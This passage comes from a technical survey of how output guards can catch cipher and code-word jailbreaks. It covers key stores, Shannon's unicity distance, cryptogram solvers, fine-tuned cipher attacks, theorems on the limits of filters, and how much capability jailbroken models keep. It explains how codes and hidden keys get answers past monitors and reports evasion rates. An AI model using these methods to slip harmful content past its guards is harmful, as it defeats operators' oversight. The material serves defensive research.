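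The compact state saved less time than its size suggests. At eight turns, the reference implementation took 73 milliseconds per turn, while Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds to read the full transcript. The reference implementation recalculates its signals over the growing conversation, so its time per turn rose to 1,743 milliseconds at 128 turns.

The eight numbers can't store a code table. The framework does keep a record of entities, but it covers only people, organisations, places and identifiers in the model's replies, and "kite" is none of these. The topic signal might rise when the conversation turns to kites and gardens. But two conversations that differ only in whether "kite" means the train or the ferry would produce nearly the same eight numbers, even though only one of the answers would be forbidden. These conclusions are inferred from the design, since none of the benchmark's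 five families of attack is a cipher.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, gave their multi-turn version of Llama Guard 3 the full text of the conversation and told it to judge the last message in that context. A message that looked harmless by itself counted as unsafe if the conversation was heading towards harm. The guard ran after every answer, and a refusal replaced any answer it flagged.

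Across seven kinds of multi-turn attack, the average success rate fell from 74.9% without a defence to 55.1% with this guard. The effect varied widely. The success rate fell only from 90.8% to 89.2% for one kind of attack, but from 80.8% to 25.8% for another. The study didn't test a version of Llama Guard that reads only the latest message, so we can't tell how much the history contributed. If a cipher's key were spread over several turns, the guard would at least have every definition in the transcript. But its prompt directs it to focus on the user's intent and doesn't include instructions to look for definitions or apply them.

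TRACE itself reduced the average to 14.5%. It is a version of the guarded model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained to write an assessment of the conversation before each reply. The assessment lists signs of manipulation, including ciphers, and scores both a harmless and a harmful reading of the user's intent. The model then answers, answers cautiously or refuses.

TRACE writes each assessment from the full conversation, so a code table from the first turn would still be there in the tenth. If an operator saved tokens by carrying forward only the assessments, the model might have a record that the user had set up a cipher but no longer have the table. As with the other two studies, this is untested, because none of the seven attacks relies on a codebook, going by Miah and colleagues' descriptions. TRACE also decides before the answer is written, so a separate guard would still have to check the ciphertext.

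### Keys outside the transcript

A guard can read every word of the chat and still lack the key. The user may have uploaded it as a file, the model may have found it on a web page or in a program's output, or it may come from a saved earlier session. In each case, the guarded model receives the key, but the guard's input may not include it. For example, a transcript might show that the user attached "names.txt" and asked when the kite leaves, but not what the file contains.

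Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, sort guards by whether they receive the prompt, the response, part of the dialogue, or the full record of an agent's actions. They found that guards often fail on forms of input they were not trained on. To address this, they presented each of 1,000 safety cases as a prompt, an answer, a conversation, and the records of one agent and of several agents working together, then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on the results.

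Fine-tuning raised the guard's F1 score on a benchmark of long agent records by 56.57 points on a 100-point scale. F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The guard's performance on ordinary prompts and answers hardly changed. The small model could therefore judge agent records after training on some. This suggests that forwarding tool results to a guard trained only on chats may achieve little, even if the results contain the whole key. The study does not test whether a guard can find a code table in one part of a record and use it in another.

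Whichever of these routes the key takes, the guard should receive everything the guarded model received for the answer, including files, tool results and any saved notes from earlier sessions. That material should include the key, since the model used it to write the answer. If a service trims a long file for the guard but not for the model, it can cut off the key's definitions. Some keys never appear in any session, so forwarding cannot supply them.

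### A running key store

If the full conversation is too long to reread at every turn, the guard can save the definitions in a separate list, called a key store. An extractor adds each definition as it appears. None of these studies tested a key store, but its parts are simple.

After the third message, the store for the kite conversation would have three entries: train → kite, noon → blue, and station → garden. Each entry should include the exact wording of the definition, who wrote it, and the turn or file it came from. A summary such as "the user has code names for travel words" can't be used to decode anything. Keeping the exact wording also makes it possible for a later check to catch a definition that the extractor misread.

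The extractor needs the existing store when it reads a new turn, because a user might write "swap the first two" in the fifth message, which can't be interpreted without the earlier entries. The store should keep old definitions, with turn numbers, because an answer from the third turn uses the code as it stood then.

If the guard reads each turn once and adds a 100-token store to every check, ten turns use at most 3,000 + 10 × 100 = 4,000 tokens. The store also puts the definitions next to the answer, which may help a language model apply them, since Goworek and Dubossarsky found that a single sentence between a definition and its use could weaken the definition. This separation doesn't affect a program that applies the table.

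The extractor will miss some definitions because they don't look like definitions when they arrive. A user might mention in the first turn that a nephew calls every train a kite, and only in the third ask for an answer in the nephew's words. The operator should therefore keep the original text as well as the store, so that the guard can reread everything when a message refers back to something the store doesn't contain or a word in the answer seems out of place. One full rescan at the tenth turn adds 2,700 tokens, but this guard still reads far less than one that rereads at every turn.

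Rescanning is also useful whenever a new entry completes a mapping. For example, if the model makes up code words in the second turn and explains them only in the fifth, the guard can't decode the second answer until then. A program can search for the new code words, so the guard's language model needs to reread only the earlier turns that contain them. If the second answer contained a private train time, the guard can't take it back, but it can stop the conversation or send it for review. To prevent the leak, the guard would have to hold back answers with unexplained code words, but it may have no reason to suspect an ordinary sentence about a kite.

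## What can a guard recover when the key is withheld or the encoding loses information?

A guard may have to judge a coded answer without the key, either because it never received the file or session that held the key or because the guarded model learned the code in training. Even with the whole key, it may be unable to restore the message because the encoding discarded part of it. In both cases, a theory from 1949 makes it possible to estimate how much the guard can still work out.

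### How much text gives away a letter table

Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), asked what a reader with unlimited time could learn from ciphertext alone. He assumed that the reader knows the type of cipher but not the key. This reader can decode the text with every possible key and rate each result by how likely it is as a piece of English. Shannon called the uncertainty that remains the equivocation:

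H(M | Y) = −Σ P(m, y) log₂ P(m | y)

The sum runs over all messages m and ciphertexts y, and the result is in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely messages, and zero bits means only one message is possible.

Shannon worked through a Caesar cipher, which has 26 possible keys and therefore 4.7 bits of initial uncertainty about the key. He opened a book at random and took the text "creases to", the end of "increases to". The table shows how his estimates changed with each letter of ciphertext.

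| Letters seen | Chance of the correct reading | Most likely wrong reading | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c: 3% | e: 13% | 4.1 bits |
| 2 | cr: 4% | ti: 28% | 3.2 bits |
| 3 | cre: 11% | per: 44% | 2.0 bits |
| 4 | crea: 37% | pern: 63% | 0.9 bits |
| 5 | creas: about 100% | none | 0 bits |

After four letters, a wrong reading still looked more likely than the right one. The fifth letter settled it because "pernf" hardly ever occurs in English.

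Wrong keys drop out because English is redundant, meaning that it uses more letters than its content needs. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry 4.7 bits. In English prose a letter carries only about 1.5 bits, because the letters around it make it partly predictable, so the redundancy D is about 3.2 bits a letter. For most ciphers, the uncertainty about the key falls by roughly that amount with each letter of ciphertext:

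H(K | Y) ≈ H(K) − D × N

H(K) is the uncertainty about the key at the start and N is the number of letters. The uncertainty reaches zero at N = H(K) / D, which Shannon called the unicity distance. For a private letter table there are 26! keys, and log₂(26!) is about 88.4 bits, so

N = 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

Shannon reached almost the same figure by another route. He used a lower redundancy, about 2.3 bits a letter, which would give 38 letters if the text used the whole table. But a text of that length leaves out several letters of the alphabet, and the reader doesn't need the rows for those, so he lowered his estimate to 27 letters. Experiments put the true figure between 20 and 30.

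The timetable sentence in its letter-table form, "qxm qbzow cmzjmu zq wkkw", has 20 letters, the bottom of that range. A reader without the table can try every sentence whose letters repeat in the same pattern. "The train leaves at noon" fits, and so do "the train weaves at noon" and "the twain leaves at noon". The three differ only in letters that occur once, so a guard would lose little by choosing the most natural one.

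When an answer is very short, the guard can be unable to recover any of it. Shannon's example of perfect secrecy is a message that can only be "yes" or "no", under a key that is equally likely to swap the two. If a user and the model agreed in an earlier session, which the guard can't read, that "kite" means yes and "blue" means no, the guard learns nothing from "kite" about whether the answer is yes or no. More computing power would not help. The answer carries only one bit, which limits the damage.

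The figure of 28 letters applies to ordinary prose. A text full of product names and quantities is less predictable, and if its redundancy were 1.5 bits a letter, the guard would need 59 letters. A random serial number has zero redundancy, so no amount of ciphertext is enough to recover the table. Shannon called a solution "highly suspicious" when the ciphertext is no longer than the unicity distance, since a clever analyst can usually find some key that produces something readable. A guard that decodes a ten-letter answer without the key should be equally suspicious of its result.

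### Solvers trained for the job

Shannon's figures describe a reader who can try every key. No guard can try all 26! keys, but trained solvers still come close to the same limit. Shen and Smith (2025), in *ALICE*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to solve newspaper-style cryptograms. These are English quotations whose letters have been replaced using a random table, with the spaces and punctuation left in place. The network never receives the table. It averages its internal representations of each symbol over every place the symbol occurs, so it always gives the same symbol the same letter.

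On texts shorter than about 30 characters, ALICE often made five or more errors, as Shannon's theory would predict. At about 75 characters, over 90% of its solutions had at most one error, and from about 150 characters, around 95% had no errors. ALICE's average error rate was 1.09% on texts under 128 characters, compared with 7.68% for the best earlier method. On longer texts, ALICE's rate was 0.06%. These rates include spaces and punctuation, which were not encrypted, so the error rates for letters alone are somewhat higher.

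For longer texts, the problem was largely solved before ALICE. A search method from 2013 already had an error rate of 0.00% above 128 characters, although its runs took hours. ALICE decoded a thousand 300-letter texts in 0.025 seconds on one graphics processor, and about 5,400 letters a second on a single core of an ordinary processor. At the single-core speed, it would decode an average Claude.ai answer in under half a second. Training took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. A network trained on only 1,500 different letter tables could solve tables that were not in its training data, but one trained on 1,000 could not do so reliably.

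An operator could therefore run a solver of this kind on any answer that looks like a letter cipher, and usually read it without the key. The guard would have to hold back perhaps the first 150 characters until the solution became stable. But the test used quotations in ordinary English, while the most important answers to check may contain formulas, part numbers and rare names. Shen and Smith found fewer errors on the most common letters than letter frequency alone would predict, so rare letters probably have more.

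General language models seem much worse at this without tools. In an earlier test in *Rashid*, GPT-5.1 failed to undo a letter cipher when it also had to guess the language. ALICE, retrained on seven languages and not told which one the text was in, read a page of a 17th-century Latin manuscript with an average error rate of 2.8%. Shen and Smith gave GPT-5 one English cryptogram of 23 letters, "simplicity saves strength". It answered "understand your limits", whose words don't all have the right lengths. In a second attempt with extended reasoning, it gave up after almost eight minutes.

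ALICE answered "simplicity soues strength". The two wrong letters are the "a" and "v" of "saves", which appear nowhere else in the sentence, so a solver needs knowledge of English to recover them. One short puzzle given to a 2025 model is little evidence of how often such models fail. The results on breaking cryptographic schemes suggest that a 2026 model that can run code could probably solve longer texts by writing a search program.

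A homophonic cipher makes the search harder by giving each letter several possible codes, which hides how often the letter occurs. If a cipher has 100 codes and each could stand for any of 26 letters, there are 26^100 possible keys (about 470 bits). The unicity distance is then roughly 147 letters. Human analysts and search programs have solved real homophonic ciphers, including one by the Zodiac killer and those in letters by Mary, Queen of Scots.

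*Attention-Augmented LSTMs for Automatic Homophonic Ciphertext Decipherment* (Bruton, Beloucif and Megyesi, 2026) reports almost perfect decoding of homophonic ciphers with a trained network. On English and Swedish texts from 1500 to 1899, with and without simulated copying errors, the character-level F1 score never fell below 0.98. But the codes in all the ciphertexts came from one shared pool, in which a given code always stands for the same letter. A key only determined which of a letter's codes a text used. The network learned the pool from over 960,000 English training passages, so it already knew which letter each code stood for. It failed on codes from outside the pool.

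This is still useful to a guard in one situation, when a code spreads among many users. An operator who has seen the code once can then decode later answers even when the conversation doesn't contain the key. Bruton and colleagues suggest a similar use for historians, who could test whether an undeciphered letter uses the same codes as a deciphered one. For a simple code table, a program that looks up each entry would do the same job without training.

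### Why code words are harder

Shannon offered his formula for "ciphers (not codes)", and a rough calculation shows why word codes are different. Suppose a codebook rearranges a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so that every word stands for some other word. The number of possible codebooks is 10,000!, and

log₂(10,000!) ≈ 118,000 bits

A word chosen at random from 10,000 would carry 13.3 bits, while a five-letter English word carries about 7.5, which leaves 5.8 bits of redundancy per word. At that rate, the guard would need around 20,000 words to recover the whole codebook, more than forty times the length of an average answer. It doesn't need the whole codebook, but most of the words in an answer of a few hundred words appear only once or twice, so the guard has little repetition to work from.

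Users are more likely to disguise a few words and leave the rest alone, as in "the kite leaves at blue". The plain words in each sentence then help narrow down what the coded ones mean.

| What the answer contains | What "kite" could mean |
|---|---|
| the kite leaves at blue | train, bus, ferry, flight, parade, guest |
| and it departs from platform two | train, tram, bus |
| after workers have cleared the rails | train, tram |

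After three sentences the guard knows almost everything about "kite", but "train" and "tram" fit equally well. If the rest of the answer contains only times and stops, more text won't help it tell them apart. Shannon describes ciphers, which he calls ideal systems, that leave several likely solutions however much ciphertext a reader collects. A letter cipher on English isn't ideal, because letters differ in how they combine with each other. Words with similar meanings appear in similar sentences, so a code that swaps them can stay ambiguous for a long time.

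Code words are also hard to notice, because a sentence about a kite, unlike gibberish, doesn't prompt a guard to look for a code. Shannon left concealment systems, which hide a message in an innocent text, out of his theory and described them as mainly a psychological problem. His calculations apply only once the reader knows that there is a cipher and what kind it is. With code words, the guard first has to estimate whether there is a code at all.

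### Keys learned in fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. A customer might teach the model its shorthand for products and routes. Users can then write in the shorthand without defining it, because the key is in the model's parameters. A guard can't find the key in the conversation, even if it reads every message, file and tool result.

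Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, built a benchmark for this problem. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B separately on several harmless datasets, such as general chat and protein data, and on seven ciphers with harmful content. Five of the ciphers produce visibly encoded text: three random letter tables, a code that replaces each character with its standard computer number, and a letter-grid cipher. The other two hide a message in ordinary-looking lines of verse.

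They compared four monitors: OpenAI's moderation service; a 2024 Claude Sonnet model without the customer's fine-tuning; the fine-tuned model itself, asked whether its own input was safe; and a linear probe on the fine-tuned model's activations. The Claude monitor and the self-check had instructions to reject encrypted messages, with examples.

| Monitor | Visible ciphers caught | Messages hidden in verse caught |
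|---|---|---|
| Moderation service | 0% | 0% and 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 100% | 46% and 81% |
| The fine-tuned model itself | 99.7% to 99.9% | 87% and 89% |
| Linear probe | 97% to 100% | 99% and 100% |

The Claude monitor, which didn't have the key, caught every visible cipher. It could do this without decoding anything, because it was instructed to reject anything encrypted. When the text looked like verse, it missed between a fifth and a half of the messages. The fine-tuned model did better on verse, presumably because it knew the code. But a provider can't rely on the fine-tuned model to check itself, because a customer who controls the training data can also train it to give wrong verdicts.

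The fine-tuned model has to work out what a coded request means to answer it, and some of that work may appear in its activations, which the probe can read and an outside reader cannot. The probe was trained on four of the ciphers and caught 97% to 99.5% of messages in the other three, one of which belonged to a cipher family not in its training data. Youstra and colleagues conclude that it detects harm independently of the encoding.

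Their benchmark can't establish that, however, because every ciphered prompt in it was harmful. As with the Llama Guard that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned, the probe may simply treat ciphered text as harmful. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on ciphers, and its accuracy jumped once the training data included a single cipher family, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers also did not test the probe against customers who try to train a model to evade it.

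They dropped two stronger ciphers from the benchmark because the fine-tuned model couldn't write usable answers in them. They also found that larger models lose less of their ability when working in cipher, so the list of usable ciphers will probably grow. They mention work by Davies and colleagues (2025) on fine-tuned models that convey information by choosing between harmless phrasings, a kind of signal the probe wasn't trained on.

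The provider does have the training file, which an ordinary guard lacks. The file must contain enough examples for the model to learn the code, so it should also contain enough for a decoder to learn it. In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025), a transformer received pairs of matching ciphertext and plaintext characters in its prompt, with a new random letter table each time. It learned to work out the table from the pairs and apply it to further text, and it was more accurate when given more pairs.

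Even part of a table helps the guard a great deal. If the guard knows the code for the 11 different letters in "the train leaves at noon", the other 15 letters can be matched to their codes in only 15! ways, or about 40 bits, and the unicity distance falls from 28 letters to about 13. A provider could extract the key when the customer uploads the file and store it with the model for the guard to use. Youstra and colleagues did not test this, and extracting the key would be harder if the file taught the code only through indirect examples.

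### When the encoding discards part of the message

Suppose that a lossy encoding makes the 26 letters share 13 symbols in pairs, with "a" and "n" both written as "a", "b" and "o" both written as "b", and so on up to "m" and "z". The timetable sentence becomes "ghe geaia leaief ag abba". Each of the 20 letters has two possible originals, so the guard, even with the complete table, faces

2^20 = 1,048,576

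possible plaintexts. Nearly all of them are nonsense, and a word list removes them quickly.

| Encoded word | Possible originals | Common English words among them |
|---|---|---|
| ghe | 8 | the |
| geaia | 32 | train, grain |
| leaief | 64 | leaves |
| ag | 4 | at |
| abba | 16 | noon |

Suppose the guard has narrowed a ciphered answer to two possible readings, "the train leaves at noon" and "the grain leaves at noon". If the operator keeps train times private but lets anyone know when a grain shipment goes, the guard has to know which reading is right to judge the answer. The conversation can settle this, because a user who asked about passengers probably got an answer about the train.

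Redundancy also explains why so few candidates survive. English has about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, and this encoding discards about one bit per letter, so a long text should usually have only one sensible reading, apart from ambiguous single words like "grain". If the 26 letters shared only two symbols, the encoding would discard about 3.7 bits per letter, which exceeds the redundancy of English, and many sensible readings would remain however long the text was.

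The same arithmetic covers a guard that has neither the key nor a lossless encoding. There are about 2^75.4 ways to divide 26 letters into pairs and assign the pairs to 13 symbols. Each letter of ciphertext now removes only 3.2 − 1 = 2.2 bits of uncertainty, so

N = 75.4 / 2.2 ≈ 34 letters

This is only slightly more than the 28 letters needed for an ordinary letter table. Removing vowels before encoding has a larger effect. Shannon noted that readers can usually restore them, but estimated that a solver would need three or four times as much ciphertext. For a letter table, that is roughly 85 to 110 letters, still a small part of an average answer.

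Numbers are harder to recover because they have little redundancy. Suppose the ten digits also share symbols in pairs, with 4 and 9 written alike and 0 and 5 written alike. Then a departure at 9:40 could equally be 4:40, 4:45 or 9:45. All four are valid times, and knowing English doesn't help a reader choose between them. The extreme case is the random code that Fang and colleagues used for comparison, whose coded words contain no information about the original text.

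Loss affects the user as well as the guard. A user who has only the answer, the key and the conversation has the same information as a guard with the key, and is left with the same four departure times. The user may be able to narrow these down with information the guard lacks, such as a timetable at home that lists only one of them. The user can also try the times in turn, by going to the station at 4:40 and again later, or ask the model another question that distinguishes between them. If the user asks another question, a guard that has kept the earlier answer can combine both answers just as the user does.

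### Judging without a single plaintext

The guard has to decide whether an answer is forbidden, and it can often do that without knowing which message is the right one. It can give each candidate a probability and add up the probabilities of the forbidden ones:

P(forbidden | x, y) = Σ P(m | x, y), over every forbidden m

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate, up to a constant that makes them sum to one:

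P(m | x, y) ∝ P(m | x) × P(y | m, x)

P(m | x) is the probability of message m given the conversation x. P(y | m, x) is the probability that the model would write the ciphertext y if its message was m. In the lossy example, "train" and "grain" produce the same ciphertext, so P(y | m, x) is equal for both and only P(m | x) separates them. If the guard estimates that a train time is 19 times as likely as a grain time given what the user asked, the probability of a forbidden answer is 95%.

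When the meaning of a code word is withheld, the operator's rules can matter more than the decoding. Suppose the guard gives "kite" a 50% chance of meaning the train, 20% each for the bus and the ferry, and 10% for a real kite. The chance that the answer is forbidden is 50% if only train times are private and 90% if all departure times are private, even though the probability of each meaning is the same in both cases.

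For most coded answers the guard will have much weaker evidence than this. Suppose that about 0.1% of conversations of a certain kind lead to a forbidden answer, and that a phrase as odd as "leaves at blue" is 50 times as common in forbidden answers as in harmless ones. The factor of 50 is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying it by the odds before the phrase appeared gives the odds afterwards:

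(0.001 / 0.999) × 50 ≈ 0.050

which is a probability of about 4.8%. Counting cases gives the same result. In a million such conversations, 1,000 lead to forbidden answers. If the phrase occurs in half of those and in 1% of the harmless ones, the guard flags 500 forbidden answers and 9,990 harmless ones.

Blocking an answer that has a 4.8% chance of being forbidden makes sense only if letting a forbidden answer through is at least 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That is hard to justify for train times but may be easy to justify for instructions that could kill many people. An operator can also send such cases to a stronger guard, as Anthropic's cascade does.

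The result depends heavily on the starting rate. With the same likelihood ratio, a starting rate of 0.01% gives a final probability of 0.5%, and a rate of 1% gives 34%. Shannon thought that errors in the starting probabilities seldom matter much in cryptanalysis, because a long ciphertext contains enough evidence to outweigh them. A guard looking at one odd phrase has too little evidence for that. The starting rate is also hard to measure, because an operator only learns about the forbidden answers it detects.

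If the guard found a second piece of evidence in the conversation, with a likelihood ratio of 50, the odds would rise to about 2.5, a probability of 71%. This holds only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If two guards both react to the word "blue" where a time belongs, they are reacting to the same evidence, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would greatly overstate the probability.

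## Does the guard have to be as capable as the model it watches?

A guard that has the whole key can still fail if the guarded model can handle a code that is too hard for the guard to decode. Guards are usually smaller than the models they check, because a guard of the same size would cost almost as much to run. Two groups of researchers have proved limits that seem to make smaller guards risky, one about the information available to the guard and the other about how long it can compute.

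### When any sentence could be in code

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, ask whether a guard that reads only the answer can judge its meaning. They start from invariance, the requirement that if a message is forbidden, so is every encoded form of it that the user can decode. If a user knows that "the kite leaves at blue" is code for "the train leaves at noon", the two sentences must get the same verdict.

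The proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that the user may know a way of decoding that the guard doesn't. Suppose the guard permits some answers and forbids others, for example:

y = "the kite leaves at blue" (permitted)
m = "the train leaves at noon" (forbidden)

Some reversible code turns m into y, because a code can pair any message with any other. The guard can't rule out that this user knows that code, so by invariance it must forbid y, which contradicts the assumption that y was permitted. The same argument works for every permitted answer. If P is the set of permitted answers and Σⁿ is the set of all texts up to n tokens long, only two possibilities remain:

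P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

Under the theorem, the guard must forbid everything or permit everything. The argument doesn't depend on computing power, so a guard as capable as the model would fail in the same way. The theorem also requires the guard to forbid anything that might encode a forbidden message, which a guard that works with probabilities doesn't try to do.

Giving the guard the conversation supplies the information it lacked, and Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result does not cover guards that use both the input and the output. However, the conversation would not be enough if the answer used public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a separate private key can decrypt it. A language model would probably need a code tool to do the arithmetic reliably, though, and the guard could check the text the model sends to the tool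 before the tool encrypts it.

The paper describes two further problems that remain when the guard sees both sides of the conversation. The first comes from Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every other program, whether that program's behaviour is permissible. A prompt can contain a program, so no guard can judge every prompt correctly. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A guard for ciphered answers also has an easier job, because it only has to run one decoding program on one answer within a time limit, not predict what the program would do with every possible input.

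The second problem is a request split across separate conversations, each with a harmless answer. Even a guard that permits only two different answers lets one bit through per conversation. An answer of average Claude.ai length has about 2,400 characters, or 19,200 bits at eight bits each. Extracting it one bit at a time would take 19,200 conversations, and the model would have to work from the same hidden text in all of them. A more capable guard would not stop this if it saw only one conversation at a time, but an operator who noticed the volume of requests could stop it.

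### Puzzles that outlast the guard

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used time-lock puzzles to prove a limit that depends on computing power. A time-lock puzzle hides a message. Anyone can make one quickly, but solving it takes a chosen amount of computation that extra processors can't speed up much. If the model can run long enough to solve the puzzle but the guard can't, only the model gets the message.

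The theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of harmful prompts that the model will act on but that no guard running much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. Such a guard can't even detect that a prompt contains something hidden.

The formal version says how much faster "much faster" is. If the puzzle takes t steps to solve, the theorem covers guards whose running time grows more slowly than

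t^ε, for some constant ε between 0 and 1

The theorem doesn't give a value for ε. As a rough example, if ε were 0.5 and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the theorem would apply to guards limited to well under a million steps, but not to a guard with a tenth of the model's compute. The limit is on running time rather than knowledge or size, so the theorem would not apply to a small guard that could run for as long as the model.

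The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that time-lock puzzles exist, which is unproven but plausible given decades of experience in cryptography. The second is a model built for the proof, which looks for a hidden puzzle in each prompt, solves it and follows the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues admit that this behaviour may be contrived. They argue that an outsider who can't inspect a model has to be prepared for any model, so one bad example is enough. That argument suits a regulator who doesn't trust the developer better than it suits a company guarding a model it trained itself. They also point out that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real thefts, including a 2016 attack on the Ethereum network that took over $60 million.

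*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze et al., 2025) derives a similar limit from the fact that guards have to run on less compute than the models they protect. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the work as showing that any filter with fewer resources than its model will have vulnerabilities. The theorem is narrower. It proves that some model exists for which every fast guard fails, and it doesn't estimate how often guards fail on the models companies actually run.

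The guard in this theorem reads only the prompt. An exchange guard could read a harmful answer written in plain words without solving the puzzle. But if the hidden instructions contained a codebook and the model answered in code, the exchange guard would not have the key, just as when the key is in a file it can't open.

A second theorem, in the revised version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), shows that guards that read the prompt and the answer together also fail, even if they run longer than the model. But the theorem uses an unusual measure of long-term harm, which neither the model nor the guard can consult and which may take far longer to compute than either can run. The paper's example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. A ciphered answer is usually a simpler case, because the user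 has to be able to read it. If the user decodes it with a table from the conversation, a guard with the same table can decode it just as quickly.

The table compares these results with a third, by Ball and colleagues, for a model that shares a secret key with the user. This third result is the closest to the case of a code learned in fine-tuning, because the customer and the model both know the code.

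| Result | What the guard reads | Guards that fail | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glukhov and colleagues | Answer only | All, however powerful | The model can apply any reversible code, and the user may know one that the guard doesn't |
| Ball and colleagues, prompts | Prompt only | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist; a specially built model |
| Ball and colleagues, shared secret | Prompt only | All with a practical running time | Functions exist that are easy to compute but hard to reverse; a specially built model with a secret key |
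| Ball and colleagues, answers | Prompt and answer | All with a practical running time | Time-lock puzzles exist; a specially built model; harm that the guard can't evaluate |

Only the second result depends on the guard being weaker than the model. In the other three, the guard lacks information, and more computing power would not realistically supply it.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. Their setting doesn't cover linear probes, because a probe reads the activations in which the guarded model works out what a hidden message means. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out detecting the message with a simple weighted sum of those activations, but it doesn't show that this would work.

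### What writing in code costs the model

A weaker guard may still be enough if answers in code are much worse than answers in plain language. Cunningham and colleagues tested this difference with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The model, which reasoned through each question before answering, scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one prompt that split up the question and disguised the output, and 49% under another.

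Guessing gives 25%, so the loss is larger than it looks. If the model either knows an answer or guesses, the share it knows is

(score − 25) / 75

which gives 66% normally, 10% under the first prompt and 32% under the second. By this estimate, one prompt cost the model about 85% of its ability on these questions and the other about half. A user who got past the guard with the first prompt would get answers barely better than chance.

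These figures don't directly measure how much ability a model loses when it uses an in-context cipher, because neither prompt used an encoding that depends on the input. A guard could have read both kinds of output without the prompt. Both prompts also scattered the question, so some of the loss probably came from reassembling it. The loss differed so much between the two prompts that a third might reduce the model's ability much less. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that attackers can find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

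Newer results support that expectation. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them using ciphers, on five sets of multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

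Stronger models are better at decoding ciphers. Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, and that models were much more likely to answer GPQA questions correctly when they decoded them successfully. Anthropic built the second stage of its production guard system from Haiku 4.5, so there may be ciphers that the guarded model can use and its guard can't read. The guard can still block a cipher that looks suspicious.

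In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues sent 25 harmful biology prompts through each jailbreak and checked the results with Anthropic's latest deployed exchange classifier. Most jailbreaks almost never got past it. Some complex ciphers got past it in 52% to 92% of attempts, but they reduced the models' ability by about a third. One automated attack that did not use a cipher got past it in 92% to 100% of attempts and reduced ability by less than 5%. So the ciphers that often evaded the guard in this test also made the answers worse, but an operator can't count on this for every attack. The researchers recommend that safety cases, the documents in which developers argue that a model is safe to release, not rely on jailbreaks making models less capable.

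Losses also depended on the task. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA, which requires the most reasoning, and by 12.0% on a test that mainly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment on a longer agentic task, Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average. The multiple-choice tests probably understate how much writing in code hurts performance, because the final answer is only a letter, whereas a page of precise instructions in cipher requires the model to encode hundreds of words correctly.

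Making a guard more capable would not fix every failure. Zhang, Feng and colleagues used the internal activations of two open guards to test whether a guard had recovered the harmful content of a disguised prompt before calling it safe. When the prompts were disguised with invisible characters between the letters, one guard recovered the content but still called the prompt safe for 8 of 100 harmful prompts, and the other did so for 7. More training on verdicts might correct these errors, since the guards already had the information they needed. The researchers could not make the same measurement for real ciphers.

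### Reasoning in plain words, answering in code

Guo, Sleight and Roger found that models usually do worse when they reason in cipher. But a model can reason in plain language and encode only its final answer. The hard part of the task is then unaffected, and the model only has to translate a finished text. For the kite question, it can look up the timetable, write "the train leaves at noon" in its private reasoning, and then replace two words.

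This probably explains some of the difference between the older and newer results. Zhu and colleagues found that letting Opus 4.6 reason at length greatly increased the number of jailbreaks that barely reduced its performance. However, their experiment doesn't separate plain reasoning from encoded reasoning, and a model with more time to reason may also decode the question better.

Plain reasoning weakens the argument that codes make answers useless, but it can make the guard's job much easier. Many services can read the model's reasoning even when they don't show it to the user. If r is that reasoning, the guard can judge

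g(x, r, y)

instead of g(x, y). When r contains a draft of the answer in plain words, the guard doesn't need to decode y at all. It can encode the draft with the user's table and check that the result matches y, which a program can do. A small guard could then handle an answer that would have been too difficult for it to decode.

There are three reasons for a guard not to rely only on a draft in the model's reasoning. The model may not write one, especially for a simple code such as "kite" for "train", which it can apply as it writes. The draft may also differ from the answer, so a guard that doesn't compare them could approve one text while the user receives another. Finally, reasoning often mentions forbidden things harmlessly. A model might write "the user wants a private train time, so I should refuse", and a guard that judged this sentence as an answer would block a refusal.

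A user can also ask the model to reason in cipher. The guard would then have no plain draft to read, but the model would again reason less well. This loss is greatest on questions that need many steps. On the recall test used by Zhu and colleagues, reasoning improved normal accuracy by only 1 percentage point, compared with 25 on GPQA. A simple fact such as a train time takes little reasoning, so the guard may get neither a readable draft nor a degraded answer. Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report testing a guard that reads the model's reasoning in this way.

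### Everything, or only what looks suspicious

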